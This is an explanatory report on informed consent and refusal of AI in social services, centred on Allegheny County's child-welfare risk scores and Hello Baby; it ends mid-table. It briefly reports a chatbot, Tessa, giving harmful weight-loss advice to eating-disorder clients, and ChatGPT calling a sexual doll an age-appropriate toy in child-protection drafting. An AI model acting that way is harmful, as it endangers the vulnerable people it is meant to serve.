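# Consent and the right to refuse AI in social services

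## What consent requires, and where clients of social services meet AI

Social services are the public and charitable agencies that find people shelter, protect children, support disabled people and help refugees. Many of them now use artificial intelligence (AI), which includes statistical models that turn a person's records into a score and software that recognises faces or writes up conversations. Informed consent means agreement by a person who knows what will happen, understands it, is able to decide, and can say no without a penalty. Social services agencies have more trouble obtaining it than doctors do before an operation, because the client usually needs something the agency controls and because much of the AI processes records out of the client's sight.

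Staff have taken up these tools faster than their employers have written rules. *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, a research summary from the English regulator, Social Work England, reports a spring 2025 survey of 155 social workers. Of these, 40% had used AI at their employer's direction, and 24% had used generative AI, which produces text or images, without that direction. In the United States, the Moritz Center for Societal Impact (2026) at the University of Texas at Austin surveyed 1,179 social workers and found that AI was becoming routine but clear guidance on its ethical use remained scarce. Most of the 103 social workers in University at Buffalo's *UB study looks at the current state of ethically balancing AI* (2026) also reported few workplace policies. These figures don't show how many clients know that staff use AI.

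### The conditions of consent

In an invented case, a woman who has slept in her car for two nights phones a city's housing line at nine on a January evening. When the worker tells her that a computer will rank that night's callers for the available beds and asks whether that is all right, she says yes.

The caller said yes without the information that consent requires. *Social Workers' Ethical Responsibilities to Clients*, part of the code of ethics of the main US professional body, the National Association of Social Workers (NASW), states that a social worker should explain a service's purpose, risks and costs, the reasonable alternatives, the client's right to refuse or withdraw, and how long the consent lasts. The caller has heard only one fact, and does not know which records the computer draws on, what it is meant to predict, whether a high score helps or hurts her, or what happens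 if she declines.

Even if the worker explains all this, the caller has to understand it, late at night and perhaps in her second language. NASW's remedies are a detailed spoken explanation, an interpreter, and a chance to ask questions. These work only if the worker knows the answers, and she may not, because according to NASW-IL's *National Survey Finds Most Social Workers Already Using Artificial Intelligence*, a release about the Moritz survey, practitioners may be using systems with built-in AI without always knowing where the AI is or what choices they have about it.

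Capacity is the ability to take in information, weigh it and reach a decision. People can have it for one decision and lack it for another, and a caller who is cold and frightened does not lose it for that reason alone. Drink or psychosis may take it away for a night. Maitra, Sleep and colleagues (2025), in *AI is being used in social services*, describe a homeless shelter in Canada that gave up facial recognition cameras because of the privacy risk, informed consent being hard to obtain from mentally unwell or intoxicated people. When a client lacks capacity, NASW tells social workers to seek permission from an appropriate third party, and a housing line at nine in the evening will rarely have one to hand. (Disability services have another answer, supported decision-making, in which someone helps the client reach her own decision.)

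Suppose the caller is sober, well informed and clear-headed, and asks what happens if she refuses. If the worker answers that the city cannot then place her, her agreement is not valid consent, however good the explanation was. If a worker will assess her by hand instead, for the same beds on the same night, she is free to refuse. Real arrangements can fall between these. The hand assessment may take three hours longer, or she may suspect that refusing marks her as difficult and have no way to check. In *The Code of Ethics for Social Work* (2012), the British Association of Social Workers (BASW) asks social workers to acknowledge their own "informal and coercive power" and that of their organisations. A caller without a bed faces that power. European and British data protection law has its own test of whether a person gives consent freely, and the same imbalance of power matters there.

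Some conditions for consent are easier to meet than others. A better phone script can supply the information, and time and an interpreter make it much easier to understand. A caller who lacks capacity at night sometimes regains it by morning. But the caller is free to refuse only if the agency sets up and staffs another way to get the bed, whatever the script says.

### Notice, choice and challenge

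Agencies can offer several things that resemble consent. They differ most in what happens to the caller who keeps quiet.

| Arrangement | What the caller can do | If she says nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Learn that a computer ranks callers | It ranks her |
| Opt-in | Agree before the agency uses it on her | It does not rank her |
| Opt-out | Tell the agency to leave her out | It ranks her |
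| Objection | Ask the agency to stop, and wait for its decision | It goes on ranking her |
| Appeal | Challenge the result once she has it | The result stands |

An opt-in can still fall short of informed consent. The worker on the housing line asked first and got a yes, but it was barely informed. An opt-out depends on adequate notice, because people can't leave a system they don't know about. BASW's *Social Work Policy Panel newsletter December 2025* (2025) lists the opportunity to opt out under informed consent, which obscures the fact that silence counts as refusal under an opt-in but as agreement under an opt-out.

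Appeals come last and reach few people. At best they lead to human review, in which a person reconsiders a result the system has already produced. A human alternative, in which a person does the work from the start, has to be in place earlier. Australia's unlawful "robodebt" scheme used automated calculations to claim debts from welfare recipients. According to *The Automated Welfare State* (2023), a book chapter on automated decisions in social services, external tribunals corrected only 0.05% of the errors in those debts, and only for people with the connections or money to pursue the matter.

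### The kinds of system

Some systems operate out of the client's sight. A predictive risk model uses past records to score how likely an event is for a person or family. Maitra and colleagues list child abuse, long-term unemployment and welfare fraud among the events that agencies have tried to predict. A support formula converts assessment answers into hours of care or a sum of money. Australia's disability insurance agency planned to match people to one of 400 template budgets this way, but shelved the plan in 2021.

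Clients encounter other systems directly. Biometric matching compares a fingerprint, iris or face with stored records to establish who someone is. AI transcription tools record a conversation, turn it into text and draft notes from it. Social Work England counts transcription software among the most common AI tools in social work. *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the London Borough of Bromley's guidance for its adult care staff, also lists sensors and cameras that detect falls.

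Some chatbots that talk with clients have done harm. The US National Eating Disorders Association withdrew one named Tessa after advocates found it giving harmful weight-loss advice to the people it was meant to support. The Australian disability agency stopped a more ambitious chatbot, Nadia, at the pilot stage. Nadia needed to keep learning from large numbers of real clients, and the agency could not accept the risk that one wrong decision would upend a disabled person's life. Clients who talk to such a system also help train it, so agencies should ask them about that use too.

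Unlike a recorder on the table, a score may be invisible to the client. She can hardly object to something she has never heard of, so notice matters most for the systems she is least likely to discover by herself.

### How records become a score

Say the housing line ranks callers by their chance of an emergency hospital admission in the next twelve months, and offers beds to the highest first. To build the model, analysts take administrative data (records that public services already hold) on 10,000 past callers and look up which of them went into hospital within the year. Then they fit a formula. A common method is logistic regression, which Australia used for its tool for sorting jobseekers. The software searches for the weights that best reproduce what happened to the 10,000. Suppose it arrives at these:

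z = −3.0 + 0.5 × (emergency room visits last year) + 0.8 × (1 if any shelter stay in the last two years) + 1.2 × (1 if any jail booking last year)

The sum z can be any number, so a further step squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The woman in the car has two emergency room visits, one shelter stay and no jail booking. Her sum is −3.0 + 1.0 + 0.8 = −1.2, which gives a probability of about 0.23. The agency has sorted its past callers by probability and divided them into ten equal groups. If 23% falls in the eighth group, the worker sees a score of 8.

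If the model is accurate on average, about 23 of every 100 callers with her probability will go into hospital and 77 will not, and the worker cannot tell from the score which group this caller is in. The score also does not explain her risk. According to *The Automated Welfare State*, statistical profiles of jobseekers are much more accurate than random allocation, but they misclassify some people and do not identify the causes of their difficulty. Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. A study of the tool used in Flanders, which relies on machine learning (methods that find more complicated patterns in larger data sets), found that jobseekers born abroad were 2.6 times more likely to be wrongly classed as at high risk of long-term unemployment.

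Gaps in the records also affect the ranking. If the caller made her two hospital visits in another county, whose records the city does not hold, the formula counts zero visits. Her sum falls to −2.2 and her probability to about 0.10, which moves her well down the list even though her health has not changed.

### Four things a client might refuse

A client may object to the use of her records, to being scored, to a tool's presence in a meeting, or to a decision made with no human involved. An agency that lets her refuse one of these does not necessarily let her refuse the others.

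If the caller withholds her hospital records and the agency enters a zero, her score falls from 23% to 10% and she may lose the bed, even though nobody meant to punish her. In child protection, where a high score can bring an investigation, withholding records could help a parent. The caller's records may also be among the 10,000 used to set the weights, and keeping them out of her own score doesn't remove them from that set.

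Refusing the score leaves the records where they are, open to any worker with access. It also leaves the caller without a place in a list ranked by score, so someone has to decide where she goes, or the agency has to reserve some beds for people without scores. Without a rule for this, a caller who refuses the score could end up at the bottom of the list.

AI tools used in meetings are the easiest for clients to refuse, because the worker can switch them off. Some workers quoted in BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) said that recording can be a problem for people with certain health issues or bad memories of, for example, police interviews. A worker who switches off the recorder may still type up notes afterwards and give them to an AI system to tidy, so clients who object to the use of AI as well as to being recorded have to say so.

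Finally, a client might accept the score and still want a person to decide. The law calls a decision solely automated if it lacks meaningful human involvement, so the extent of the caseworker's role matters. Caseworkers in Germany, Switzerland, Greece and Slovenia make the final decision on what a jobseeker's profile recommends, while Australian caseworkers have had little room to override it. A caseworker's involvement meets the client's request only if the caseworker has the final say.

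### What the professional codes ask

NASW rewrote much of its code with technology in mind and called the result the most substantive revision since 1996 (NASW, 2017). Under the revised code, social workers should discuss their policies on technology with clients and obtain informed consent before starting to provide a service through technology, and again before making an audio or video recording. If a client does not want a service through technology, the social worker should help her find another method. NASW's *Ethical Standard of the Month* summarizes this as telling clients about any technology in use, with its pros and cons, and giving them choices about how and when it will be used.

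These clauses fit an AI transcription tool well, since it makes a recording, but they are a poor fit for a risk score. Their instructions to verify a client's location and assess her suitability for "electronic and remote services" suggest that the drafters were thinking of video calls. A caller whose records are run through a model is not receiving an electronic service in that sense.

The British code calls for informed consent except where the law requires a social worker to protect someone from a risk of serious harm. BASW's *Generative AI and Social Work* (2025) applies this principle to chatbots and similar tools. Social workers should not enter sensitive personal information into a generic tool without the person's informed consent, because the information could become training data. The guidance also warns that some clients will not want to consent to generative AI handling their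 information, but it gives no instructions for those cases.

Both codes guide individual professionals, and the British one binds only BASW's members. Better drafting would not fix this weakness. Neither code binds a county that buys a scoring system, and the worker on the phone may have no power to switch the system off. NASW's *Current and Future Actions* announced that delegates were due to vote on an amended code on November 18, 2026. The group revising the code has recommended separate guidance on AI.

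### Should agencies ask at all?

Professional bodies hold that consent protects a client's autonomy and that social workers should seek it. The Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI counts a failure to collect informed consent among the inappropriate or irresponsible uses of chatbots in care, and the journal article *Artificial Intelligence in Social Work* lists informed consent and client autonomy first among the ethical issues. Asking for consent also has practical benefits. A client may know something that the agency does not, for example that her former partner works in the office that holds her file, and an agency that has to ask must be able to explain what it is doing. But when a person has nowhere to sleep, her agreement is poor evidence that she accepts the system. Asking may even leave her worse off than not asking, because the agency can cite her consent when the system's score turns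 out to be wrong.

Agencies that score people without asking can argue that they are carrying out a statutory duty. A parent who could veto an investigation could veto a child's protection, and the child cannot consent to anything. Beds also have to be allocated, and one caller's refusal affects everyone else in the queue. The codes lend this argument some support. NASW accepts that a legal obligation, such as a duty to report child abuse, can override loyalty to a client, and it lets social workers limit a client's self-determination where there is a "serious, foreseeable, and imminent risk". But a duty to investigate or to allocate is not a duty to use a predictive model, and agencies did both jobs before they had one. A 23% chance of something within a year is also hardly imminent. NASW expects social workers to tell clients about these limits, and to tell people who receive services involuntarily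 how far they may refuse. Under this code, an agency with a statutory duty may not need a client's permission, but it still has to give notice.

A more sceptical view holds that consent puts the burden on the weakest party, who must read, judge and refuse while in need, and that someone else should rule out harmful uses beforehand. The tribunal figures from Australia support this view, since a protection that people had to claim for themselves went to the few who could claim it. Perron, Goldkind and colleagues (2025), in *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI*, reject blanket opposition to AI but want agencies to avoid some uses altogether, including automated decisions on benefits eligibility and child placement. The information commissioner in the Australian state of Victoria went further and banned generative AI from child protection work, which protected families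 without requiring them to refuse anything. The ban followed a case in which a worker drafted documents with ChatGPT, which described a doll used for sexual purposes as an age-appropriate toy.

But a ban also decides for people who might have chosen otherwise. A client may prefer to have AI take notes so that her social worker can look at her. A caller with a long hospital record may do better with the formula than with a tired worker's impression, since human assessors misclassify people too. Perron and colleagues draw the line at decisions without "meaningful human oversight", but it is unclear whether a worker who has ninety seconds to approve a ranked list provides it. For any use the ban still allows, the caller faces the same question on the phone and needs to know what happens if she says no.

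## The Allegheny Family Screening Tool: parents scored without being asked

Since August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a predictive risk model called the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to score families reported to its child abuse hotline. It does not ask the parents for permission. The county Department of Human Services' web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, calls it the first tool of its kind in child welfare. Counties in Colorado and California have since introduced similar tools.

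### One call to the hotline

Suppose a teacher phones to report that a seven-year-old boy keeps coming to school hungry and unwashed. He lives with his mother and his three-year-old sister. The mother saw a county-funded counsellor for depression some years ago.

Pennsylvania requires counties to investigate every report that meets its definition of child abuse. The teacher's report of possible neglect falls under general protective services, a category of reports that the county may investigate or dismiss. According to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), this category made up 11,751 of the 15,768 reports in 2017. The tool helps staff choose which reports in this category to investigate.

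The screener records the teacher's account, checks it against official records, adds anyone else in the household and looks everyone up in a data warehouse that links records from many public services. One click then produces a score from 1 to 20. For each child, the model estimates the chance that a judge will order the child removed from home within two years. A score of 20 means the estimate falls in the highest 5%. The screener sees only the highest score in the household, so if the boy scores 12 and his sister 16, the report gets a 16.

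What happens next depends on the score and the children's ages. Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gave these rules in a review of research on such models:

| Score and ages | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20, with a child under 16 in the household | "High-risk protocol", without a number | Investigate |
| 1 to 12, with every child aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", without a number | Dismiss |
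| Any other combination | The score | None |

Supervisors can override either default. Under the first version of the tool, used until November 2018, they sent for investigation 61% of the reports in the highest category and 31% of those with low scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) found that caseworkers elsewhere seldom changed a decision to match a score.

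If the supervisor opens an investigation, a different worker visits the family, judges whether the allegations are true and helps decide whether the children should go into foster care. That worker never sees the score. While the first version was in use, about 9% of these investigations led to the removal of at least one child within 90 days.

### The records behind the score

The second version of the tool (a third has followed) used child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health and birth records, its developers report in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019). From 451 candidate variables, their method selected 126 and gave each a weight. They dropped records of welfare payments and food stamps, which the first version had used, because these no longer matched the data used to build the original model.

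The model's accuracy was measured on pairs of children in which a judge later removed one child from home but not the other. The model gave the removed child the higher score in about 76% of pairs, where guessing would achieve 50%. It was slightly less accurate for Black children (74%) than for others (77%).

The mother's counselling counts towards the score because the second version of the tool used whether each person in the report had ever received behavioural health services, and how many days had passed since the last one. Researchers at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) found that using county mental health and similar services could add up to three points to a child's score, according to an Associated Press (AP) report carried by Youth Today. Three points would lift a household from 15 to 18, where investigation becomes the default. A mother who had paid a private therapist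 would have left no such record with the county.

Some families get no score because the county holds nothing on them beyond details such as age and address. In April 2017 they accounted for about 10% of reports. Under the tool's first version, staff investigated 23% of reports without a score, compared with 41% of all reports. Families with no history may well be at lower risk, so the gap does not show that the tool treated anyone unfairly. But a parent can reliably avoid a score only by never having dealt with the services that supply the county's data warehouse.

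### What a parent can learn, correct or refuse

The mother in the example cannot get her score from the investigator, who does not have it. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services lets only the screener and the screening supervisor see it, and excludes the courts. The Pulitzer Center's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022), an AP investigation, found that families and their lawyers were not allowed to know the scores either. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer who represents parents, told the AP that many people did not know the county used the tool. Frank recalled a judge who demanded a family's score. The county resisted, saying it did not want the number to influence the case.

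A parent can find the county's web page by searching online, but it is poor notice. It says the score estimates the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm", while the county's own research review says the model predicts removal by a judge. These are different events, since some harmed children stay at home and a court may remove a child before any harm occurs. The page also does not explain how a parent could see her score, challenge it or opt out.

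A parent has little chance of correcting the records. A joint study of the tool by the ACLU and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group found no mechanism to amend past data, according to a summary by the MacArthur Foundation, which funds both groups. Staff can report a score they think is wrong. State rules require the county to delete old hotline reports, which removes them from the calculation. Unfounded reports are deleted after one year and 120 days, while founded ones stay for at least five years.

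The county confirmed to the AP that for more than two years staff sometimes saw the wrong score because of a technical fault. The scores were too high for some children and too low for others, and no parent could have spotted the mistake in their own case.

A parent cannot decline to be scored, because Allegheny County's rules require screeners to generate a score before they finish a decision. The score covers every child in the household, including those the caller never mentioned.

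### Why the county did not ask

Before the launch, the county commissioned an ethical review from two academics, Tim Dare in Auckland and Eileen Gambrill at Berkeley. In *Ethical Analysis* (2017), they accept that predictive models make meaningful consent difficult, perhaps impossible. Agencies combine data from many sources and use it for new purposes, so people who give information can hardly foresee where it will end up. Many also had no real choice about giving it. The law requires birth and criminal records, and people who need a service may have to hand over information to get it.

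They then argue that the county may go ahead anyway, largely because it scores families only after a call to the hotline. A call gives at least some grounds for looking further. The county had also considered scoring every child at birth, when there would be no particular reason to suspect a family and therefore no reason to set aside the normal expectation of consent. That would also have meant opening far more families' records. (The county's later programme for newborns, Hello Baby, lets families opt out.)

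Their remaining argument is that staff were already entitled to read these records when a call came in, so the tool is a more effective way of doing something already permitted. Dare and Gambrill add that the strength of this argument depends on how far the tool provides information that a diligent screener could, in principle, have found without it.

The county accepted the conclusion. Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017) put consent and privacy under the heading "not considered to be areas of concern". The county gave three reasons: the tool uses only data that screeners could already open, the county owns the data and has the right to use them to protect children, and only people who would have used the data anyway see the result. It gave the same reasons in reply to the reviewers' request for protocols on the records of people only marginally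 involved in a call, such as another adult in the home.

### How far the argument reaches

The argument's central point is sound. Letting parents refuse to be scored could leave a child unprotected, and the parents with the most worrying records would be the most likely to refuse.

None of this explains why a parent should not learn about the score afterwards. By then the screening decision has been made, and telling the parent does not make the child less safe. In 2022, two Colorado counties with similar tools took a different approach. Larimer County, which was testing its tool, planned to share scores with families, and one of its managers told the AP that it would be unethical not to. Douglas County said it would share them on request.

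Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny's Department of Human Services, told the AP that the county keeps scores from parents because knowing them could discourage people from seeking services when they need them. The worry is reasonable, but it is hard to reconcile with the county's claim that consent is not a concern. Parents would be put off because using a service can raise their score, which can happen whether or not they know. If secrecy keeps people coming to counselling, the county is withholding a fact that might have changed their minds.

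The condition about the diligent screener is also hard to satisfy. By the county's account, screeners before 2016 had to review the relevant records but could not efficiently open and make sense of them all. A screener could read that the mother had seen a counsellor, but could not have weighed that fact against more than a hundred others in the 30 to 60 minutes it usually takes to process a report. The tool therefore gives the county a practical power that it previously had only in theory. That is the main reason to want the tool, and also a reason to ask again whether people who gave their information to a clinic would accept this use of it.

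A phone call can also be weak evidence, yet the tool draws on the same records whether the caller is a teacher or an estranged partner. The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. The developers removed that prediction partly because high scores could reflect custody disputes, in which people call repeatedly about the same issue.

The burden falls mainly on people who depend on public services. Bruce Noel, who oversaw the county's screeners, told the AP that the people in the county's data would get higher scores than "white middle class folks" who have less to do with public systems. Dalton said the county was considering adding private insurance data, which would make the scoring more even by extending it to more people who had not agreed to it. But in the first version of the tool, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of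 families.

Dare and Gambrill would answer that the tool should be compared with the old system, which had faults of its own. Before the tool, staff investigated 48% of the lowest-risk cases, of which only 1% led to foster care within two years, and dismissed about a quarter of the highest-risk ones. The evidence on race is less settled. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that from August 2016 to May 2018 the tool's scores marked 32.5% of Black children reported for neglect for a "mandatory" investigation, compared with 20.8% of white children, and that staff reduced the disparity by departing from the scores. In 2022 an unpublished analysis by the tool's developers found no statistically significant effect on the racial gap in investigations. A 2023 study, which Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites, found a more favourable result. Among the highest-risk reports,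 the gap in investigation rates fell from 10.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Two of the study's three authors, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, had led the tool's development.

Better average decisions justify using a model without permission, but even on the favourable figures they do not justify hiding its result from the person it describes, or settle whether it should use counselling records. The county could leave out records of treatment that parents sought voluntarily, measure how much accuracy the model lost, and publish the finding. Putnam-Hornstein defends including them because every child welfare risk assessment she knows of, on paper or computer, considers parents' mental health and substance use. That is a fair point about relevance, but a worker who asks a mother about her depression at least gives her the chance to explain that she recovered.

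### What parents and workers wanted instead

Dare and Gambrill's approval assumed that a high score would lead to help rather than punishment. Many people who have been through the system doubt that it does. Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, held seven online workshops with 35 people. Fourteen said they were parents affected by child welfare agencies, and 20 had worked for an agency or studied child social work, with some overlap. Each workshop began with ten minutes on how the models work, followed by an hour of discussion and 20 minutes in which participants designed alternatives. The researchers worked independently of any agency and asked whether agencies should use such models at all.

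Of the 32 participants who answered the survey, 19 disagreed that current models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust child welfare agencies to make unbiased decisions, and one did. One mother said she had called a domestic violence hotline for help, but was then investigated and had her child removed. Another described workers stripping her child and searching her cabinets. Several participants said that fear of being reported leads families to hide their difficulties instead of asking for support. Dalton feared that disclosing scores would have the same effect.

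Participants proposed using the records to evaluate the agency, its workers and the people who make reports. One argued that a family's six earlier cases show six times the agency failed to help. Others suggested a tool that would tell teachers and other professionals when not to report a family and where to send it for help. Some would let models direct childcare, housing or money to families, provided this did not bring more surveillance. The non-technical proposals included better staff training, direct payments to families and abolishing the child welfare system.

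If agencies kept the models, participants wanted strict limits on reusing data, regular checks for racial bias, no demographic data or postal codes, and a say for affected families in decisions about policy and technology. This last demand resembles consent, but a community would give or withhold it instead of each parent. A dangerous parent therefore couldn't veto the tool's use during her own investigation. Allegheny met with community groups before the launch, but consultation doesn't by itself give people a say in the decision.

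These results are limited evidence about Pittsburgh. Most participants were Black or Latina women in New York or California, and the researchers found them through contacts in social work and an organisation for affected parents, whose members may be more critical than most. Few had been in foster care themselves. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services replied that the concerns did not appear justified, and that nobody had shown participants the evidence of narrower racial gaps. This reply at least partly answers the objection about bias, but not the complaints about surveillance and lack of control, which would remain even if the model were perfectly accurate.

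### The disability complaints

In the autumn of 2021 Andrew and Lauren Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their seven-month-old daughter to hospital because she was refusing her bottle. The county placed her in foster care that November. Frank, who later represented Andrew Hackney, told the ABA Journal (*Does artificial intelligence discriminate in child neglect case assessments?*) that when the couple asked their caseworker how to get her back, the caseworker replied that "the machine" had labelled them high-risk. But the county says no caseworker ever sees a score. The Hackneys could not see the score themselves, so they could not check which account was right.

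After lawyers from the US Justice Department contacted her, Frank filed a complaint for the Hackneys with its Civil Rights Division. She also filed or assisted with complaints for two families affected by mental health conditions or recovery from addiction. The legal argument rests on the Americans with Disabilities Act, which bars state and local governments from discriminating on the basis of disability. Critics such as the law professor Robyn Powell say the act rules out screening criteria that single out disabled people, and that a record of mental health treatment is one such criterion. An AP report carried by the Pittsburgh radio station WESA (2023) described the department's interest as a significant turn towards possible legal consequences for the tool.

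Frank says the department formally opened an investigation in February 2023. The department declined to comment, and no outcome is publicly known. Its silence is only weak evidence that the tool is lawful, because the Civil Rights Division's priorities have changed. According to a July 2025 memo from Senator Welch's office, new policy statements directed the division's lawyers to prioritise the president's executive orders, and the division dropped investigations, cases and settlements.

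The Hackneys have also sued the county, caseworkers and supervisors in state court for disability discrimination, according to Ward (2024) in *Intellectually disabled parents sue Allegheny County CYF for taking away their baby*. The claims Ward describes concern what staff did, such as withholding services and giving misleading testimony, so the case may never examine the score. In January 2024, a family court judge had allowed the county to seek a permanent placement for the girl with her foster parents.

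### Later decisions: New York and Indiana

New York City's Administration for Children's Services applies its model later, to families already under investigation. The model estimates how likely a child is to be severely harmed in the future, and the agency uses the result to pick cases for an extra internal review. In May 2025 the technology news site The Markup reported that the agency did not tell families when the model had flagged them, and that the model's factors included the family's neighbourhood and the mother's age. Participants in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, many of them New Yorkers, had objected to both kinds of factor.

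Focal News' *Indiana DCS Launches Pilot to Match Foster Children Using Algorithm* (2026) reports that Indiana has begun a three-year, $600,000 federal pilot to match foster children with families, probably with the help of AI. The children will live with the result and are in a poor position to refuse it.

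## Hello Baby: newborns' families scored unless they opt out

Allegheny County's second predictive risk model scores families whom nobody has reported. In September 2020 the county launched Hello Baby, which offers help to parents of newborns, and it uses the model to decide which families to approach first. Dare and Gambrill had defended the hotline score partly because a call gives the county some reason to look at a family. That part of their defence doesn't apply to Hello Baby, because a birth is no such reason, but parents can opt out of the score and decline the help.

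The county starts this early because it often hears about families too late. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Update* (2023), almost 80% of the county's deaths and near-deaths from abuse and neglect between 2009 and 2016 involved children under three. In about half of those cases, nobody had contacted child welfare beforehand. Existing help also tended to miss high-need families. *Implementing the Hello Baby Prevention Program in Allegheny County* (2020), by the model's developers Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and Benavides-Prado, reports that only 15% of the county's newborns received any prevention service, and that most families in home visiting programmes did not have high or complex needs.

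### From the maternity ward to the score

Suppose a woman gives birth on 1 March. Before she goes home, hospital staff give her a handout about Hello Baby and tell her how to keep her family's records out of the model. They also tell her that she can still get help through an ordinary referral if she opts out.

Once the county has the birth record, it sends the mother a postcard that repeats the explanation and gives a deadline for opting out. According to the developers, she has 20 days from the day the card is sent, but according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Hello Baby Frequently Asked Questions*, she has two weeks from the day it arrives. She can opt out by filling in a form on the programme's website or by phoning the department, where a worker can mark her record during the call. She needs to give only names and dates of birth.

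If the county receives no opt-out request, it runs the model about six weeks after the birth, around 12 April. The resulting score, from 1 to 20, determines how much help the county offers.

| Tier | Score | Who gets in touch | Help on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | Any | Nobody, beyond the general information | Helpline, website, text messages from volunteer mentors |
| Family Support | 17 or 18 | A neighbourhood family centre | Home visits, parent coaching, help with housing, nappies and food |
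| Priority | 19 or 20 | A specialist team | A peer worker and a social worker until the child turns three |

These score bands come from Lysy's *Hello Baby*, which retells a federal profile of the programme. At launch, only a score of 20 led to the Priority tier, and the Family Support tier included scores as low as 15.

Hello Baby scores families unless they opt out, but it needs the mother's consent to enroll her in the service. A worker contacts her to ask, and she can leave the service at any time.

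Since October 2023, according to Lysy, a second algorithm has scored families as soon as hospitals refer them, without waiting for the birth record. This happens before a postcard could arrive, so a mother who objects would have to say so in the hospital. Wiseman (2024), in *Targeting Support to Families at Greatest Risk*, reports that the county now identifies some families before the birth, from hospital records of prenatal visits.

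### What a late refusal can still stop

If the mother finds the postcard on 20 April and phones the county, she can refuse the visits but not the score. The county uses the records of parents who opt out late or never reply. It promises never to report a family simply for declining services. Putnam-Hornstein told TalkPoverty (2019) that the process was "truly voluntary from start to finish", and the county uses the same phrase. That is accurate for the services, but the score is voluntary only until the opt-out deadline.

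A staff guide from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2020) gives outreach workers a fairly frank answer for a mother who asks how she got on the list. They are to explain that the county matches birth records with its other records and estimates the family's chance of future child welfare involvement. Parents reported to the hotline get no such explanation. But the suggested answer also has workers say that they receive only names and contact details. Vaithianathan and colleagues report that the electronic referral also includes dates of birth, gender, Social Security numbers and a flag showing that the model generated it. The county told parents that nothing would indicate this.

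The county has given conflicting accounts of what happens to the score afterwards. It tells parents that it will not keep the information on file, electronically or on paper. But its *Response to Independent Reviews of the Hello Baby Predictive Risk Model* (2020) says the county will permanently maintain the databases for everyone it scores, for research and validation, and let only its analysts see them. The developers describe the same arrangement, so the county probably keeps the score. Deleting it would achieve little anyway. Veale (2019) points out in *Draft Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families* that anyone with a copy of the model and the family's records could calculate the same score again.

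The county treats a mother who ignores the postcard as having agreed to be scored, but if she then ignores the outreach workers, they may keep trying to reach her. One provider told the federal researchers that some families had not responded three months after referral and were evidently not interested, but that its staff had to show their funder they had made every effort. The county has also offered a $25 gift card to families who sign up in the hospital, a small but real inducement for a mother short of money.

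### What the model predicts, and how well

The model estimates the chance that the county will remove a child from home before age three because of maltreatment. Its developers built it from anonymised records of 52,520 births between 2012 and 2015. The parents in those records could not opt out because the programme did not yet exist.

The developers started with 459 possible predictors and used a form of logistic regression called LASSO, which puts a limit on the total size of the weights:

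|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₖ| ≤ t

Every weight uses up part of the limit t, so many fall to exactly zero and their predictors drop out, leaving fifty-nine. These include birthweight, the mother's age, smoking, court and shelter records, and earlier reports to child welfare. One counts reports the county dismissed about the mother when she was a child, so even a dismissed report from her childhood can affect her baby's score.

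Unlike the hotline tool, this model does not use records of mental health treatment, because the county holds them only for people with public insurance. The county told one reviewer that it had also tried not to make poverty a factor, but the model's predictors include whether private insurance paid for the birth, whether the mother received federal food aid during pregnancy, and how long she had received public housing support.

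In *Using a Predictive Risk Model to Prioritize Families for Prevention Services*, Vaithianathan, Benavides-Prado and colleagues (2025) trained the model on 39,365 births and tested it on the other 13,155. Two of them, Vaithianathan and Putnam-Hornstein, receive continuing funding for work with the county. The model scored 93% (an AUC of 0.93) on the same test with pairs of children on which the hotline tool scored 76%. But high-risk families are probably easier to pick out among all births than among families who have already been reported.

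The top 5% of the test group is about 658 families. About 131 of them (19.9%) had a child removed before age three, and about 527 did not. Those 131 made up 54.1% of all removals in the test group, so there were about 242 removals in total, and roughly 111 of them were in families the model placed outside the top 5%.

Precision = 131 / 658 ≈ 19.9%

Recall = 131 / 242 ≈ 54.1%

Precision is the share of selected families who later have a child removed, and recall is the share of all removals that the selected families account for. Vaithianathan and colleagues swap the two labels in their abstract and results table. The labels are correct in the 2020 report, which gives a very slightly different count of families in the top group (662).

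Even a perfect model would have had low precision, because there were 658 places and only 242 removals, so about 63% of the selected families would have had no removal. The developers regard these errors as inefficient but unlikely to harm anyone, and an unneeded visit from a worker bringing nappies is milder than an unneeded investigation. Cruder methods also do worse than the model. Families in its top group were 22 times as likely as others to have a child removed, compared with about three times for a random selection of families on Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

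The model is worse at predicting the deaths that prompted the programme. The 2020 report counts 93 violent, accidental or maltreatment-related deaths and near-deaths. Based on its rates, about 21 were in the top group, 50 in the middle tier and 22 among everyone else. The errors also differ by race. About 10% of non-white newborns were in the top group, compared with 3% of white newborns. In the test data, 16% of the non-white children in that group were later removed, compared with 25% of the white children. The developers respond that other hardships, such as homelessness and jail, were about equally common among white and non-white families in the group.

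### Two reviews and the county's replies

The county commissioned ethics reviews from Michael Veale, a technology policy researcher at University College London, and Deborah Daro of Chapin Hall, a research centre at the University of Chicago. Neither opposed the programme. These were their main points about consent, with the county's replies:

| Reviewer | Point | County's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Veale | Use the score only for voluntary help, never to start an investigation | Agreed |
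| Veale | Provide another way into the services, based on human judgement | Agreed; hospitals and other partners can refer families |
| Veale | Make a binding public pledge against new uses | A local task force would examine the issue |
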